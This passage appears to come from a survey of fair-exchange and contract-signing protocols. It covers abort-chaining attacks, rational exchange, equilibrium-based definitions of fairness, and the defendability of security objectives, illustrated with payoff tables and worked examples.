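Fairness was harder to restore. Chadha and colleagues tried small changes without success, then rewrote the third party's procedure using the central idea from Baum-Waidner and Waidner. For each signer who has received an abort token, the third party now records the highest levels of promise that an honest signer could have sent before making its request. It reverses the abort only if the new request contains a higher promise from each of these signers. Chadha and colleagues found no errors when they checked the protocol in Mocha with three or four signers, but they warned that this was not a proof.

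Mukhamedov and Ryan showed that the repaired protocol is unfair with five or more signers. *Game-Based Verification of Multi-Party Contract Signing Protocols* describes their attack as an example of abort chaining. Dishonest signers send the third party abort and resolve requests in an order chosen so that it has to refuse an honest signer who has already sent out a signature. The four-signer attack above follows a similar pattern, since each refusal sets up a later one.

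Mukhamedov and Ryan published their own protocol in 2008, with a proof that it is fair. It needs *n*(*n* − 1)(⌈*n*/2⌉ + 1) messages for *n* signers, where ⌈*n*/2⌉ is half of *n* rounded up, so five signers exchange 80. Zhang and colleagues checked it with Mocha for fairness and timeliness and found no flaw with up to five signers. The full fairness check for five signers was too large for Mocha, so they built a separate model for each possible abort-chaining attack. They considered only cases with four dishonest signers, reasoning that a smaller group can do nothing that a larger one cannot.

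Zhang and colleagues found an attack on the fairness of another published protocol, a three-signer one that Mauw, Radomirović and Torabi Dashti had designed to use as few messages as possible while preventing abort chaining. Its designers had verified it only at a conceptual level. Zhang and colleagues repaired it, and the repaired version passed the check. The attacks found in these studies are solid evidence because anyone can follow them by hand. A check that finds no attack is weaker evidence when it covers only a fixed number of signers, as the repaired Garay-MacKenzie protocol showed.

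### Strategies that a signer cannot follow

Mocha evaluates a formula as if every player could see the entire state of the game, including messages between other players. Jamroga and colleagues object that no real signer has this knowledge. They describe a protocol in which Bob gives the third party his signature and a secret bit, then receives Alice's signature. Alice gets Bob's signature only if she then sends the third party a matching bit.

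This protocol is fair by Kremer and Raskin's formula because Alice has a strategy, which is to send 0 in the states where Bob chose 0 and 1 in the states where he chose 1. But she can't see which state she is in, so she can only guess.

In a less artificial case, Alice sends the third party a request and Bob sends it his signature. If her request arrives first, she has to repeat it later to get Bob's signature, but if his signature arrives first, she loses it by repeating the request. She cannot know which arrived first, but the formula is true here as well.

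Jamroga and colleagues reply with a stricter notion of strategy, taken from Schobbens, in which a player must choose the same action in situations the player cannot tell apart. The formula must also change, because Alice can be at risk even when Bob has no sure way to cheat. In the guessing protocol, Bob cannot be certain of cheating Alice, because she may guess correctly, but she cannot be certain of avoiding a loss either. The revised formula therefore requires that Alice have a strategy to avoid every unfair state. When players see everything and move one at a time, the two formulas are equivalent, because whenever one side has no winning strategy, the other side has one.

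The objection matters little for ASW, because Alice's strategy of asking the third party when a message fails to arrive depends only on what she has received herself. She does not need to know whether Bob has already gone to the third party. For the multi-party protocols, Jamroga and colleagues point out that the favourable results rest on a timeliness check that assumed full knowledge. The invariant version of fairness does not mention strategies, so the remaining question is whether a signer can always end the exchange using only what he or she has seen. A signer who is stuck in these protocols normally asks the third party and stops after its reply, which requires no hidden information, so the results probably still hold, although Mocha's check does not establish this.

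### Fair protocols that achieve nothing

None of these definitions rules out a protocol in which nobody sends anything, so designers also need effectiveness. In terms of strategies, this means that Alice and Bob together have a strategy that gives them both a signed contract. Adding this requirement is enough for the strategic version of fairness, but Jamroga and colleagues show that it is not enough for Kremer and Raskin's formula.

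Suppose Alice can quit the two-message exchange before she sends anything. The protocol is effective, because she can send her signature and Bob can reply. It also satisfies the fairness formula, because she can quit. But no single strategy both keeps her safe and gets her a contract, since she has to quit to be safe and sign to get a contract. The Garay-MacKenzie protocol may likewise satisfy the formula even with four signers, because signer 2 could have avoided the attack by never sending a promise.

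Jamroga and colleagues therefore combine the two properties in one formula. Alice and Bob must have a joint strategy, in which Bob follows the rules, that leads to both having signatures. At every point until then, Alice must be able to protect herself if Bob stops cooperating. The two-message exchange fails this test as soon as Alice sends her signature. ASW passes if messages arrive, because Alice can turn to the third party at any point before she has her contract.

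This combined formula works when the players can see the whole state and move one at a time. If Alice cannot tell whether Bob is still honest, the formula can be true even though she would need one strategy for an honest Bob and another for a dishonest one. But she needs a single strategy that protects her against any Bob and also produces a contract with an honest one. ATL cannot express this requirement for players with limited information, but Strategy Logic can, because its formulas can refer to the same strategy more than once.

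## Fairness as an equilibrium between signers with payoffs

Protecting Alice against anything Bob might do normally requires a third party. If she knows what Bob wants, she may need less help, because she only has to worry about cheating that benefits him. On this approach, a protocol succeeds if following it is a Nash equilibrium.

### The two signing games

With the payoffs that Jamroga and colleagues chose, the two-message exchange gives this table, in which Alice's payoff comes first:

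| | Bob stops | Bob signs |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice stops** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Alice signs** | 0, 3 | 2, 2 |

The only equilibrium is for both Alice and Bob to stop. For Bob, stopping is never worse than signing and sometimes better, so it weakly dominates signing. The top right cell has the same payoffs as the top left, but it is not an equilibrium, because Alice would sign if Bob planned to reply.

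Alice might still hope that Bob is honest. If he replies with probability *q*, she gets 2*q* on average by signing and 1 by stopping. She should therefore sign only if *q* is above 1/2, and these payoffs give her no reason to think it is.

Adding a third party changes only the bottom left cell, where both signers now get 1. Both signing becomes a second equilibrium, and signing now weakly dominates stopping for both. Alice can sign without trusting Bob, because she gets at least 1, the same as she would get by stopping.

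### A protocol as one plan among many

Real protocols offer more choices than signing and stopping. Buttyán, Hubaux and Čapkun (2003), in *A Formal Model of Rational Exchange*, show how to turn a whole protocol into a game. The players are Alice, Bob, the third party if there is one, and the network. In each round, every participant who has not quit can wait, quit, or send any messages they can construct, and then the network delivers the messages. In the basic model, the network has only this action. Treating it as a player makes it easy to study a network that delays messages, by giving it more actions.

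The model limits how a signer can cheat. Signers may send only messages that someone running the protocol could accept. They cannot run several exchanges at once or interfere with messages between others, so the model does not cover the replay attack on the ASW protocol.

A player's strategy can depend only on the messages the player has sent and received, and on the round number. This avoids the problem with Mocha, where signers can have strategies that use information they do not have. The protocol is a set of strategies, one for each participant, and a participant cheats by following any strategy other than the assigned one.

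A signer's payoff is a gain minus a loss. The gain is *u*⁺, the value to the signer of the other's item, and the loss is *u*⁻, the cost of giving up one's own. Buttyán and colleagues assume only that *u*⁺ is greater than *u*⁻ and that both are positive, since otherwise nobody would want the exchange. This leaves four possible payoffs:

| Outcome for a signer | Payoff | If *u*⁺ = 2 and *u*⁻ = 1 | Jamroga and colleagues |
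|---|---|---|---|
| gets the other's item, keeps own | *u*⁺ | 2 | 3 |
| both items change hands | *u*⁺ − *u*⁻ | 1 | 2 |
| nothing changes hands | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| gives own item, gets nothing | −*u*⁻ | −1 | 0 |

The last two columns differ by 1 in every row. Adding the same number to all of a player's payoffs does not change which strategy is best, so the two groups describe the same preferences.

Caballero-Gil, Hernández-Goya and Bruno-Castañeda (2007), in *A Rational Approach to Cryptographic Protocols*, arrive at the same order. They observe that without any assumption about preferences, a rational party would never send anything, so they assume that each party values the other's secret more than the privacy of its own, which is again the condition that *u*⁺ exceeds *u*⁻. This condition makes the exchange worth having but does not remove the temptation to cheat, since Bob still stops in the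 two-message exchange, which satisfies it. Honesty becomes an equilibrium in their analysis because they also require the protocol to be fair.

### What makes an exchange rational

Syverson introduced the term "rational exchange" in 1998 for protocols that give self-interested parties no reason to cheat. Buttyán, Hubaux and Čapkun (2002), in *A Formal Analysis of Syverson's Rational Exchange Protocol*, contrast it with fair exchange. A rational protocol ensures only that a dishonest party does not gain, so an honest party may still suffer, which a fair protocol prevents.

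The formal definition of fairness has two parts. First, the strategies that the protocol prescribes for Alice and Bob must form a Nash equilibrium, assuming the third party and the network work correctly. Second, neither signer may prefer the outcome of any other Nash equilibrium. The two-message exchange fails the first condition. The exchange through a third party meets both. Its other equilibrium gives each signer a payoff of 1 instead of 2, so neither prefers it.

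In the same model, a protocol is fair if Alice, by following it, is sure to get Bob's item whenever he gets hers, whatever strategy he uses. The same must hold with the roles reversed. The strategy that the protocol prescribes must itself work, whereas strategic fairness required only that Alice have some strategy that works. So if the protocol lets Alice wait forever, it does not help that she could have called the third party.

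### Why fairness implies rationality

Buttyán and colleagues proved that every fair protocol is rational if it also meets three conditions:

- It is effective, so both signers get what they want if both follow it.
- It is closed for gains. If one signer gains the other's item, the other has lost it.
- It is safe to back out of. A signer who quits at the very start loses nothing.

The first half of the proof shows that neither signer can increase their payoff by deviating alone. If both follow the protocol, both gain because it is effective, and both bear a loss because it is closed for gains, so each has a payoff of *u*⁺ − *u*⁻. The only higher payoff is *u*⁺, which would require Alice to obtain Bob's item and keep her own. But Bob is following the protocol, so by fairness he gets her item whenever she gets his, and she then loses it. The same argument applies to Bob.

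The second half shows that neither signer prefers another equilibrium. Suppose Alice preferred another one. She would again have to get *u*⁺, which means gaining Bob's item without losing hers. Bob would then lose his item and gain nothing, for a payoff of −*u*⁻. But he could get at least 0 by quitting at the start, so he is not playing his best strategy and this is not an equilibrium.

The second half does not use fairness. Any effective protocol that meets the other two conditions satisfies the second part of the definition, so it remains only to check whether a signer can gain by deviating alone.

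The repaired version of ASW meets the conditions when the network is reliable. Honest signers end up with a contract, a signer who holds a contract has bound the other signer, and nobody is bound before sending a promise. Following it is therefore an equilibrium for signers who gain more from the contract than they give up.

This conclusion depends on payoffs staying the same throughout the exchange. The payoffs of the stockbroker from the first section can change, because the sale is worth more to her if she finds cheap shares. She therefore gains by delaying, even though the protocol is fair. Buttyán and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their definition of fairness may not be adequate when values change over time.

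### Unfair protocols that give no reason to cheat

The converse of the theorem is false, which helps parties who cannot use a third party. In *Building Blocks for Secure Services*, Buttyán (2002) gives the example of a smart card that buys a ticket from a vending machine. The card has no network connection, so it can reach a third party only through the machine. A dishonest machine could block every request, so a protocol like ASW would not protect the card.

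Jakobsson's 1995 payment protocol shows how an exchange can be rational without being fair. It uses digital coins that the payer can rip in two. Half a coin is worth nothing, and a spent half cannot be spent again. Alice sends Bob half a coin, Bob provides a service, and Alice sends the other half. If Bob keeps the first half and does nothing, Alice loses her coin, but Bob gains nothing. If Alice withholds the second half after the service, Bob goes unpaid, but she saves nothing because she can no longer use the coin.

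Buttyán's thesis contains a small game with the same structure. Each player's gain is 3 and each player's loss is 2. Told as a coin payment, it has these outcomes:

| How the exchange ends | Alice's payoff | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Alice never starts | 0 | 0 |
| Bob stops after the first half coin | −2 | 0 |
| Alice withholds the second half | 1 | −2 |
| Both finish | 1 | 1 |

Finishing is an equilibrium, because Bob's payoff would fall from 1 to 0 if he stopped, and Alice's cannot rise above 1. In the only other equilibrium, Alice never starts and Bob would have stopped if she had, and both do worse. The game also meets all three side conditions of the theorem. But it is unfair, because Alice can take the service and leave Bob with a loss of 2.

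An earlier report, *Toward a Formal Model of Fair Exchange* (Buttyán and Hubaux, 2000), explains when the two notions differ. It assigns each side a payoff of 0 for a completed exchange, a positive payoff for an advantage and a negative one for a disadvantage. It calls a protocol "safe fair" if an honest party's payoff never falls below 0, and "Nash equilibrium fair" if following the protocol is an equilibrium. It also assumes that the payoffs never add up to more than 0, since cheating does not create wealth. If Alice is honest and her payoff is at least 0, Bob's is at most 0, so he gains nothing by cheating. Safe fairness therefore implies Nash equilibrium fairness.

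The reverse implication holds if the payoffs always add up to 0, because then whatever one party loses, the other gains. The coin protocol doesn't meet this condition, because when Bob cheats by stopping early, Alice loses a coin and nobody gets it.

A plain exchange of signatures lacks this feature. If Bob keeps Alice's signature and sends nothing, he gains what she loses. To make the exchange rational without a third party, a designer has to make Alice's signature worth less to Bob if he doesn't send his own.

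### Syverson's protocol

*Weakly Secret Bit Commitment* (Syverson, 1998) reduces the value of a stolen item by delaying access to it. The main tool is a commitment that anyone can open after a predictable amount of work. Alice encrypts her item with a key *k* and publishes *w*(*k*), which fixes the key without revealing it at once. Bob must do a long sequence of calculations to recover *k* from *w*(*k*).

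Rivest, Shamir and Wagner's time-lock puzzles provide such a commitment. Opening one requires repeatedly squaring a number modulo n. Each squaring needs the previous result, so a faster processor helps but extra processors do not. Alice can prepare the puzzle quickly because she knows the prime factors of n, which give her a shortcut.

The protocol has three messages, each signed by its sender:

| Message | Sender | Content |
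|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice | a description of her item, the item encrypted with *k*, and *w*(*k*) |
| 2 | Bob | his item, for example a payment, and message 1 |
| 3 | Alice | *k* and message 2 |

Each message contains the previous one, so if Alice uses message 2 to prove that Bob received her encrypted item, she also proves that he paid. Likewise, if Bob uses message 3 to prove that he paid, he also proves that he received the key.

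After message 1, Bob could refuse to pay and open the commitment himself. Syverson's answer is to sell things that lose value quickly, such as short-term investment advice, or things too cheap to justify the work. After message 2, Alice could withhold the key, but she would gain nothing and damage her reputation. She could also put rubbish in message 1, but Bob would discover this when he opened the commitment, and her signature on both the description and the rubbish would prove the fraud.

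Syverson admits that protocols of this kind do not in general provide even weak fair exchange, although the paper's subtitle lists fair exchange as an application. If Alice never sends the key, Bob has paid for advice that will be stale by the time he can read it.

Buttyán and colleagues proved that the protocol is nonetheless rational, under these assumptions:

- The network delivers every message in the round in which a participant sends it.
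- Alice's item loses value for Bob over time and is worthless before he can open the commitment. In round 3, when the key should arrive, it is still worth more to him than his payment.
- Alice bears the cost of her item as soon as she sends it in encrypted form, for instance because she has already done the work of producing it.
- If she sends rubbish, she pays a penalty much larger than the value of the items.

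As before, the proof shows that neither signer can beat the payoff from an honest exchange. Alice would have to get Bob's payment without bearing the cost of her item, but he pays only after receiving message 1. If that message contains her real item, she has borne the cost, and if it contains rubbish, she pays the penalty. Bob would have to get the key without paying, or get it before round 3, but Alice sends it only after receiving his payment, which cannot happen before round 3. A second argument, like the one in the general theorem, rules out any equilibrium that either of them would prefer.

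The third assumption is hard to satisfy when the item is a signature. Alice loses by signing only if Bob can hold her to the contract. If he can still do so after opening the commitment, he has a reason to keep his own signature and wait. Otherwise, she loses nothing by sending message 1, so she has a reason to take his signature and withhold the key. The protocol would work only for the few contracts that still burden Alice after the delay but no longer benefit Bob.

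Syverson also describes a longer version in which both sides encrypt their items and each commitment is easier to open than the last. Suppose both items are useful for about three days. Bob would need four days to open the commitment in the first message, and Alice would need a day to open the one in the second. The next three would take Bob four hours, Alice forty minutes and Bob one minute, and the sixth message would reveal Bob's key. Cheating gets easier as the exchange goes on, but the cheater gains less from it because they are closer to getting the item anyway.

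### When the network is slow

The three-message protocol is no longer rational if the network can delay messages without limit. Buttyán and colleagues model such a network as choosing which messages to deliver in each round, and they require honest behaviour to be an equilibrium whatever the network chooses. Suppose that both signers are honest but the network holds back message 3 until Bob gives up waiting. Bob has then paid and received nothing. He would have done better to stay out, so honest behaviour is no longer an equilibrium.

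They suggest using the protocol only between neighbouring devices in a wireless network, where a limit on delays is realistic. When they wrote, it was an open question whether any rational exchange protocol could tolerate unlimited delays.

The proof that fairness implies rationality still works with a slow network if the protocol meets the side conditions whatever the network does. Buttyán was unsure whether any fair protocol could be effective on such a network. ASW is not effective there, because an attacker can block the connection between the signers.

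### When Alice does not know Bob's payoffs

So far each signer has known what the other wants, but Alice often has only a rough idea of what Bob wants. Game theorists handle this with Bayesian games, in which each player has a type that determines their payoffs, and the others know only how probable each type is. *An Extended Model of Rational Exchange Based on Dynamic Games of Imperfect Information* (Alcaide, Estévez-Tapiador and colleagues, 2006) extended the theory of rational exchange in this direction, and *Bayesian rational exchange* (Estevez-Tapiador, Alcaide and Hernandez-Castro, 2008) continued the work.

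Suppose Bob in the two-message exchange can be one of two types, loyal or disloyal. The loyal Bob, from the first section, values Alice's regular business and gets only 1.5 by keeping her signature without replying. The disloyal Bob gets 3 by doing the same. If Alice thinks Bob is loyal with probability 0.8, her expected payoff from signing is 1.6, compared with 1 for stopping. In equilibrium she signs, the loyal Bob replies and the disloyal Bob does not.

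All the players are doing the best they can, yet Alice is cheated in one exchange in five. An equilibrium in a Bayesian game therefore does not guarantee a fair outcome. The protocol is also not rational in the earlier sense, because one type of Bob has a reason to break its rules. If the share of loyal Bobs fell below one half, Alice would stop signing, even though the protocol had not changed.

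### Would signers play the equilibrium?

In a Nash equilibrium, no player gains by deviating alone, but this does not explain how the players got there. Jamroga and colleagues complain that in many protocols it is unclear why the participants would play an equilibrium at all. They suggest that people may settle into stable behaviour by playing the same game repeatedly, or may reach the equilibrium by thinking the game through. Two strangers who sign a single contract can reach it only by thinking the game through.

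This objection matters little in the small game with the third party. Signing is at least as good as stopping whatever the other signer does, so neither has to predict the other. Buttyán and Hubaux suggested requiring something similar, that following the protocol be a dominant strategy. Their definition is very demanding, because honest behaviour must be strictly better than every alternative in all cases. Signing does not meet it even in this game, since a signer whose partner stops gets 1 whether they sign or stop.

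Jamroga and colleagues also object to the second part of the definition of rationality, which requires both signers to prefer the prescribed equilibrium to every other. Even if they do, they choose separately, and each may doubt that the other will play it. The coin game shows that such doubts can be reasonable. Once Bob has provided the service, Alice gets 1 whether or not she sends the second half. If she sends it with probability *p*, providing the service gives Bob *p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 2 on average. He should provide it only if *p* is above 2/3, but he can't infer *p* from Alice's payoffs. The protocol is still rational under the definition, because Alice never withholds the coin in either equilibrium. Bob has the same worry about the key in Syverson's protocol.

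A Nash equilibrium can also depend on a threat that nobody would carry out. Suppose that in the two-message exchange Alice can sue if Bob keeps her signature. Suing would leave Bob with 0, but legal costs would leave Alice with −1, whereas she gets 0 if she accepts the loss. If Alice plans to sign and to sue if cheated, Bob's best reply is to sign, and neither gains by changing plans alone. The protocol satisfies both parts of the definition. But Alice would have no reason to sue once Bob had cheated, so he will cheat if he realises this.

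Game theorists exclude such cases by requiring a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each player's plan is the best choice at every point in the game, including points the players never expect to reach. Alice's plan to sue does not meet this requirement. In the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, Alice does not sign, because Bob would keep her signature.

The penalty in Syverson's protocol raises the same question. To prove that Alice sent rubbish, Bob has to do all the work of opening the commitment, and he finds nothing useful inside. Syverson therefore proposed that Bob receive enough compensation to make the work worthwhile. Buttyán and colleagues subtract the penalty from Alice's payoff whenever she sends rubbish, so their proof assumes that somebody will always expose her.

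The same requirement helps the exchange through a third party. In Jamroga and colleagues' version, the third party asks Bob for his signature only after it has received Alice's. Bob then gets 2 by signing and 1 by stopping, so a plan to stop is not credible. Alice can foresee that he will sign, so she signs first. The poor equilibrium in which both stop is therefore not subgame-perfect. It survives if the third party does not tell either signer what the other has done, because Bob then has to choose without knowing whether Alice has signed.

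## Fairness when the signers' payoffs are unknown

Testing whether following a protocol is an equilibrium requires knowing what Bob wants, or at least how likely each type of Bob is. Designers rarely know this, because strangers may use the same protocol for contracts of every kind. Jamroga and colleagues therefore assume only that certain participants prefer the outcomes the designer wants. A second paper, *On Defendability of Security Properties* (Jamroga, Melissen and Schnoor, 2014), applied this idea to ASW.

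### When a protocol counts as correct

Suppose for now that the payoffs are known, and choose an objective and a solution concept. The protocol is correct if every combination of strategies that the solution concept selects leads to an outcome in the objective. If the solution concept selects nothing, every possible outcome must be in the objective. Write SC(Γ, *u*) for the combinations that the solution concept selects in the game Γ with payoffs *u*, Σ for all combinations, and γ for the objective. The protocol is then correct if

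SC(Γ, *u*) ⊆ γ when SC(Γ, *u*) is not empty, and γ = Σ otherwise.

Melissen defends this definition as a middle way. Requiring every run to be fair would be too strong. In ASW, a signer who is owed a contract may lose interest and decide not to ask the third party for it, and it seems wrong to blame the protocol for that. But requiring only that some run succeeds, as definitions of effectiveness usually do, would be too weak. In one of Melissen's examples, Alice and Bob each send the third party a signature and a bit, and it forwards the signatures only if the bits match. A successful run exists, but two strangers have no way to agree on the bit. Signers could face a similar problem if the third party had little memory and they had to contact it at about the same time.

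Whether this protocol passes depends on the solution concept. If both signers want the contract, their bits match in every Nash equilibrium in which both sign, because either signer would switch if the bits differed. But if we exclude only weakly dominated strategies, sending 0 and sending 1 both remain, so the bits can still differ. A signer can find an undominated strategy without knowing what the other wants, but reaching a Nash equilibrium usually requires that knowledge and some way to coordinate. *Verification with Common Knowledge of Rationality for Graph Games* (2024) shows more generally that if a system meets its specification whenever the players are rational, know that the others are, and so on, then it also meets it in every Nash equilibrium.

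The clause about an empty selection is needed because a game without any equilibrium would otherwise meet the requirement that every equilibrium be acceptable. Brice (2026), in *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games*, calls this problem the temptation of chaos. Jamroga and colleagues avoid it by treating every outcome as possible when there is no equilibrium. Brice's milder remedy is to accept strategies that fall short of a player's best reply by at most ε, using the smallest ε for which such near-equilibria exist.

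### Why some assumption about payoffs is necessary

Jamroga and colleagues prove that requiring a protocol to be correct for all possible payoffs, as a cautious designer might, amounts to requiring every outcome to be acceptable. If every participant gets 0 whatever happens, renaming the strategies leaves the game unchanged, and a suitable renaming turns any combination of strategies into any other. A solution concept that ignores names must therefore select all combinations or none. In both cases every combination must be in the objective, in the second because of the clause about an empty selection.

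Under Nash equilibrium, the result does not depend on participants being indifferent to every outcome, which would be unusual. Melissen picks any unacceptable outcome and gives every participant a payoff of 1 for it and 0 for all others. Nobody can gain by deviating, so the unacceptable outcome is an equilibrium.

A single protocol may not suit everyone, even under plausible restrictions on payoffs. Jamroga and colleagues cite a result by Asharov and Lindell on secret sharing, in which several people hold pieces of a secret and want to reconstruct it. The number of rounds in such a protocol must depend on the participants' payoffs, even if they are all known to prefer learning the secret to not learning it.

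Another approach is to leave the payoffs as unknowns and work out which conditions on them make the protocol secure. *CheckMate* (Brugger, 2023) describes a program that does this for blockchain protocols. The program translates a security property into arithmetic formulas with symbols in place of payoffs, and an automated solver checks them. *Scaling CheckMate for Game-Theoretic Security* (2024) explains that if the answer depends on how two symbols compare, the program considers the cases separately. *Automated Security Analysis of Blockchain Protocols* (Rain, 2025) extends the method to very large games. In the two-message exchange, we can find the condition by hand. Both signing is a Nash equilibrium exactly when Bob gains no more by walking away than by replying. Such a condition is useful to Alice if she can tell whether it holds for Bob.

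### Defenders

Jamroga and colleagues make a non-numerical assumption about preferences. A group of participants supports an objective if each of them strictly prefers every outcome in it to every outcome outside it. The group can defend the objective if the protocol is correct for all payoffs under which the group supports that objective, whatever the other participants want. The group's members are the protocol's defenders.

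Support is a strong requirement. With the usual payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, neither signer supports fairness, because each would most like to be the only one with a contract. But each supports his or her own protection, which for Alice includes every outcome except the one in which only Bob has a contract. Supporting an objective also differs from being honest, because it depends on what participants want, not on whether they follow the rules. If a protocol is badly designed, its defenders might even have to break the rules to reach the objective.

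Adding a defender never makes a protocol fail, because it leaves fewer payoffs to check. Jamroga and colleagues can therefore define a protocol's security level as the collection of smallest groups that can defend the objective. If the level is {{Bob}, {third party}}, for example, the protocol works if either Bob or the third party supports the objective.

With no defenders, we again require correctness for all payoffs. If everyone is a defender, the protocol is correct under any solution concept that always selects at least one outcome and never selects an outcome when everyone would prefer another. Subgame-perfect equilibrium can fail the second condition even when players can see every move, contrary to what Jamroga and colleagues say. In the two-message exchange, it gives both signers 1, although both would prefer the 2 that they get by signing. Everyone together can still defend any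 objective under this solution concept, because the last player who can steer the game into the objective will do so, the player before can count on this, and so on back to the start.

Having defenders and having a strategy are separate conditions. In the earlier example of the expensive third party, Alice could protect herself but was not a defender, so this framework would not rely on her. Two defenders may also have a joint strategy but fail to use it, like players who get stuck in the poorer equilibrium of HiLo.

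A single defender doesn't have this coordination problem. Suppose Bob supports an objective and has a strategy that guarantees it whatever the others do. In any Nash equilibrium, he does at least as well as he would with that strategy, and every outcome outside the objective is worse for him. So the outcome of every Nash equilibrium lies in the objective.

### What all participants together can defend

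If an objective fails even when everyone supports it, no smaller group can defend it either. Jamroga and colleagues proved that everyone together can defend a nontrivial objective under Nash equilibrium exactly when it meets two conditions.

The closure condition is that from every unacceptable outcome, some player can reach an acceptable one by changing only his or her own strategy. To see why this is necessary, suppose that at least two players must change strategy to get from some unacceptable outcome to the objective. Suppose also that every player's payoff is 100 for outcomes in the objective, 1 for this outcome and 0 for all others. Everyone prefers the outcomes in the objective, but no player can get more than 1 by changing strategy alone, so the unacceptable outcome is an equilibrium.

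The knot condition requires at least one acceptable outcome to lie outside every strategic knot. A strategic knot is a loop of acceptable outcomes in which each step is a change by one player, together with any path that leads into the loop. At least two players must take part in the loop, because one player cannot gain at every step and return to the start. If every acceptable outcome belongs to a knot, we can choose payoffs so that some player always wants to move to another outcome, and the game has no equilibrium.

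If both conditions hold, no unacceptable outcome is an equilibrium, because some player could move into the objective and would want to. There is also an equilibrium inside the objective. If the players start from an acceptable outcome outside every knot and make profitable changes one at a time, they never leave the objective, because they all support it, and they never enter a loop. Since the game is finite, they must eventually stop, and they stop at an equilibrium.

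The two-message exchange shows how the closure condition works:

| Alice | Bob | Outcome | Fair? | Effective? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Stop | no exchange | yes | no, and two changes away |
| Stop | Sign | no exchange | yes | no, but Alice can fix it |
| Sign | Stop | only Bob has a signature | no, but either can fix it | no, but Bob can fix it |
| Sign | Sign | both have signatures | yes | yes |

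Fairness meets both conditions. The one unfair outcome is a single change away from a fair one, and the three fair combinations form a chain, not a loop. So if Alice and Bob both support fairness, every equilibrium is fair without a third party. Effectiveness fails the closure condition because both signers would have to change their choices at once. The exchange through the third party fails it for the same reason.

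In these games several combinations of strategies lead to the same outcome, whereas the proof assumes that each leads to a different one. The 2014 paper restates the theorem with a graph that joins two outcomes if one player can get from one to the other by changing strategy. In this form the theorem gives the wrong answer for the exchange through the third party. The graph joins "no exchange" to "both have signatures", because one signer's change is enough when the other is already signing, so the exchange passes the test for effectiveness. But it is still an equilibrium for both signers to stop. The closure condition has to hold for every combination of strategies that leads to a bad outcome, not just one. Jamroga and colleagues left out the proof for lack of space.

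A knot can appear when the signers agree about fairness but disagree about something minor. Suppose that each can sign in the morning or in the evening, and Bob can also cheat. Neither wants Bob to cheat, but Alice would like them to sign at the same time of day and Bob would like them to sign at different times:

| | Bob: morning | Bob: evening | Bob: cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice: morning** | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |
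| **Alice: evening** | 1, 2 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

In each of the four fair outcomes one signer wants to switch, and when Bob cheats he wants to stop cheating. So there is no equilibrium in pure strategies, and the protocol is not correct under the definition. The definition seems too strict here, because cheating is Bob's worst choice whatever Alice does. If the signers may choose at random, there is an equilibrium in which each picks morning or evening with equal probability and Bob never cheats.

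### Better equilibria and random choices

The closure condition excludes poor equilibria, such as both signers stopping. We don't need it under the solution concept mentioned earlier, which discards any equilibrium that is worse for everybody than another. Jamroga and colleagues call the remaining equilibria optimal and prove that the knot condition is then enough. If some acceptable outcome lies outside every knot, some equilibrium satisfies the objective, and all the defenders prefer it to any equilibrium that doesn't. Two signers who both support effectiveness can therefore defend it, even in the two-message exchange.

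Random choices help the signers who disagree about the time of day, but they can also create bad equilibria. A mixed strategy is a plan for choosing among ordinary strategies with fixed probabilities. When signers can use mixed strategies, a protocol is correct only if every outcome that can occur in a selected equilibrium is acceptable. In Melissen's protocol with the bits, suppose that both signers have decided to sign and have only the bit left to choose. If Alice picks hers by tossing a coin, Bob does equally well with either bit, and vice versa. If both toss coins, they are therefore in equilibrium, and the exchange fails half the time.

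Jamroga and colleagues conclude that under Nash equilibrium with mixed strategies, even all the participants together can defend only the trivial objective that contains every outcome. This is almost right, but they overlook objectives that restrict only one player, such as "Alice signs". If Alice supports this objective, signing is better for her whatever Bob does, so she signs in every equilibrium. Their proof assumes that every strategy appears in some acceptable outcome, but no outcome in which Alice stops is acceptable here. Fairness and effectiveness restrict the combination of both signers' choices, so this exception doesn't apply to them when each combination counts as a separate outcome.

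For optimal equilibria with mixed strategies, Jamroga and colleagues state that all the players together can defend an objective exactly when it splits into a separate requirement for each player. Effectiveness splits this way, since it requires that Alice sign and that Bob sign. With two signers, every objective that splits is defendable, but so are some that do not split. For example, suppose Alice and Bob each choose a bit, and the objective is that the bits match. This objective does not split, because the right bit for Alice depends on Bob's. It is still defendable, because the equilibrium in which they toss coins is worse for both than matching on either bit, and so is not optimal.

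### How hard it is to check

How hard a protocol is to check depends on how it is described. A payoff table lists every combination of strategies, so it is usually far longer than a protocol description, which lists only the possible steps. A signer who faces twenty choices between two actions, for example, has about a million strategies. Jamroga and colleagues assume that a computer can quickly test whether a given combination of strategies is rational and whether it meets the objective.

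| Question | Starting from the table | Starting from the protocol's steps |
|---|---|---|
| Is the protocol correct for given payoffs? | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Is it correct for all payoffs? | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Can a given group defend the objective? | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |

When a problem is coNP-complete, a counterexample is easy to check but may take exponential time to find. Checking all payoffs is hard even with the full table, because there are exponentially many ways to rank the outcomes. Brice obtained the same complexity for checking every Nash equilibrium in parity games, which are played on graphs and can go on forever.

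The closure and knot conditions depend only on which outcomes are acceptable and which are one change apart. A program can therefore determine in polynomial time, without trying any payoffs, whether everyone together can defend an objective under Nash equilibrium.

### Who has to support fairness in ASW

In ASW, the signers exchange promises, then Alice reveals *x*, and Bob reveals *y*. Jamroga and colleagues state that, with a reliable third party, each signer can defend their own protection, both under Nash equilibrium and when the signers may use any undominated strategy. Neither signer has to care whether the other gets a contract. With the usual payoffs, each signer supports their own protection, so every rational outcome protects both and is fair.

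Under Nash equilibrium, little about this result is specific to ASW. Either signer can stay safe by never taking part, so by the argument about single defenders, there is no equilibrium in which a signer who supports his or her own protection ends up without a contract while the other has one. The same is true of the two-message exchange.

Undominated strategies do distinguish the two protocols. In the two-message exchange, signing is undominated for an Alice who prefers a mutual contract to none, and stopping is undominated for a Bob with the usual payoffs. If both play these strategies, Alice is cheated. In ASW, if Bob has permanently stopped sending messages, Alice never does worse by asking the third party to abort or resolve than by waiting forever.

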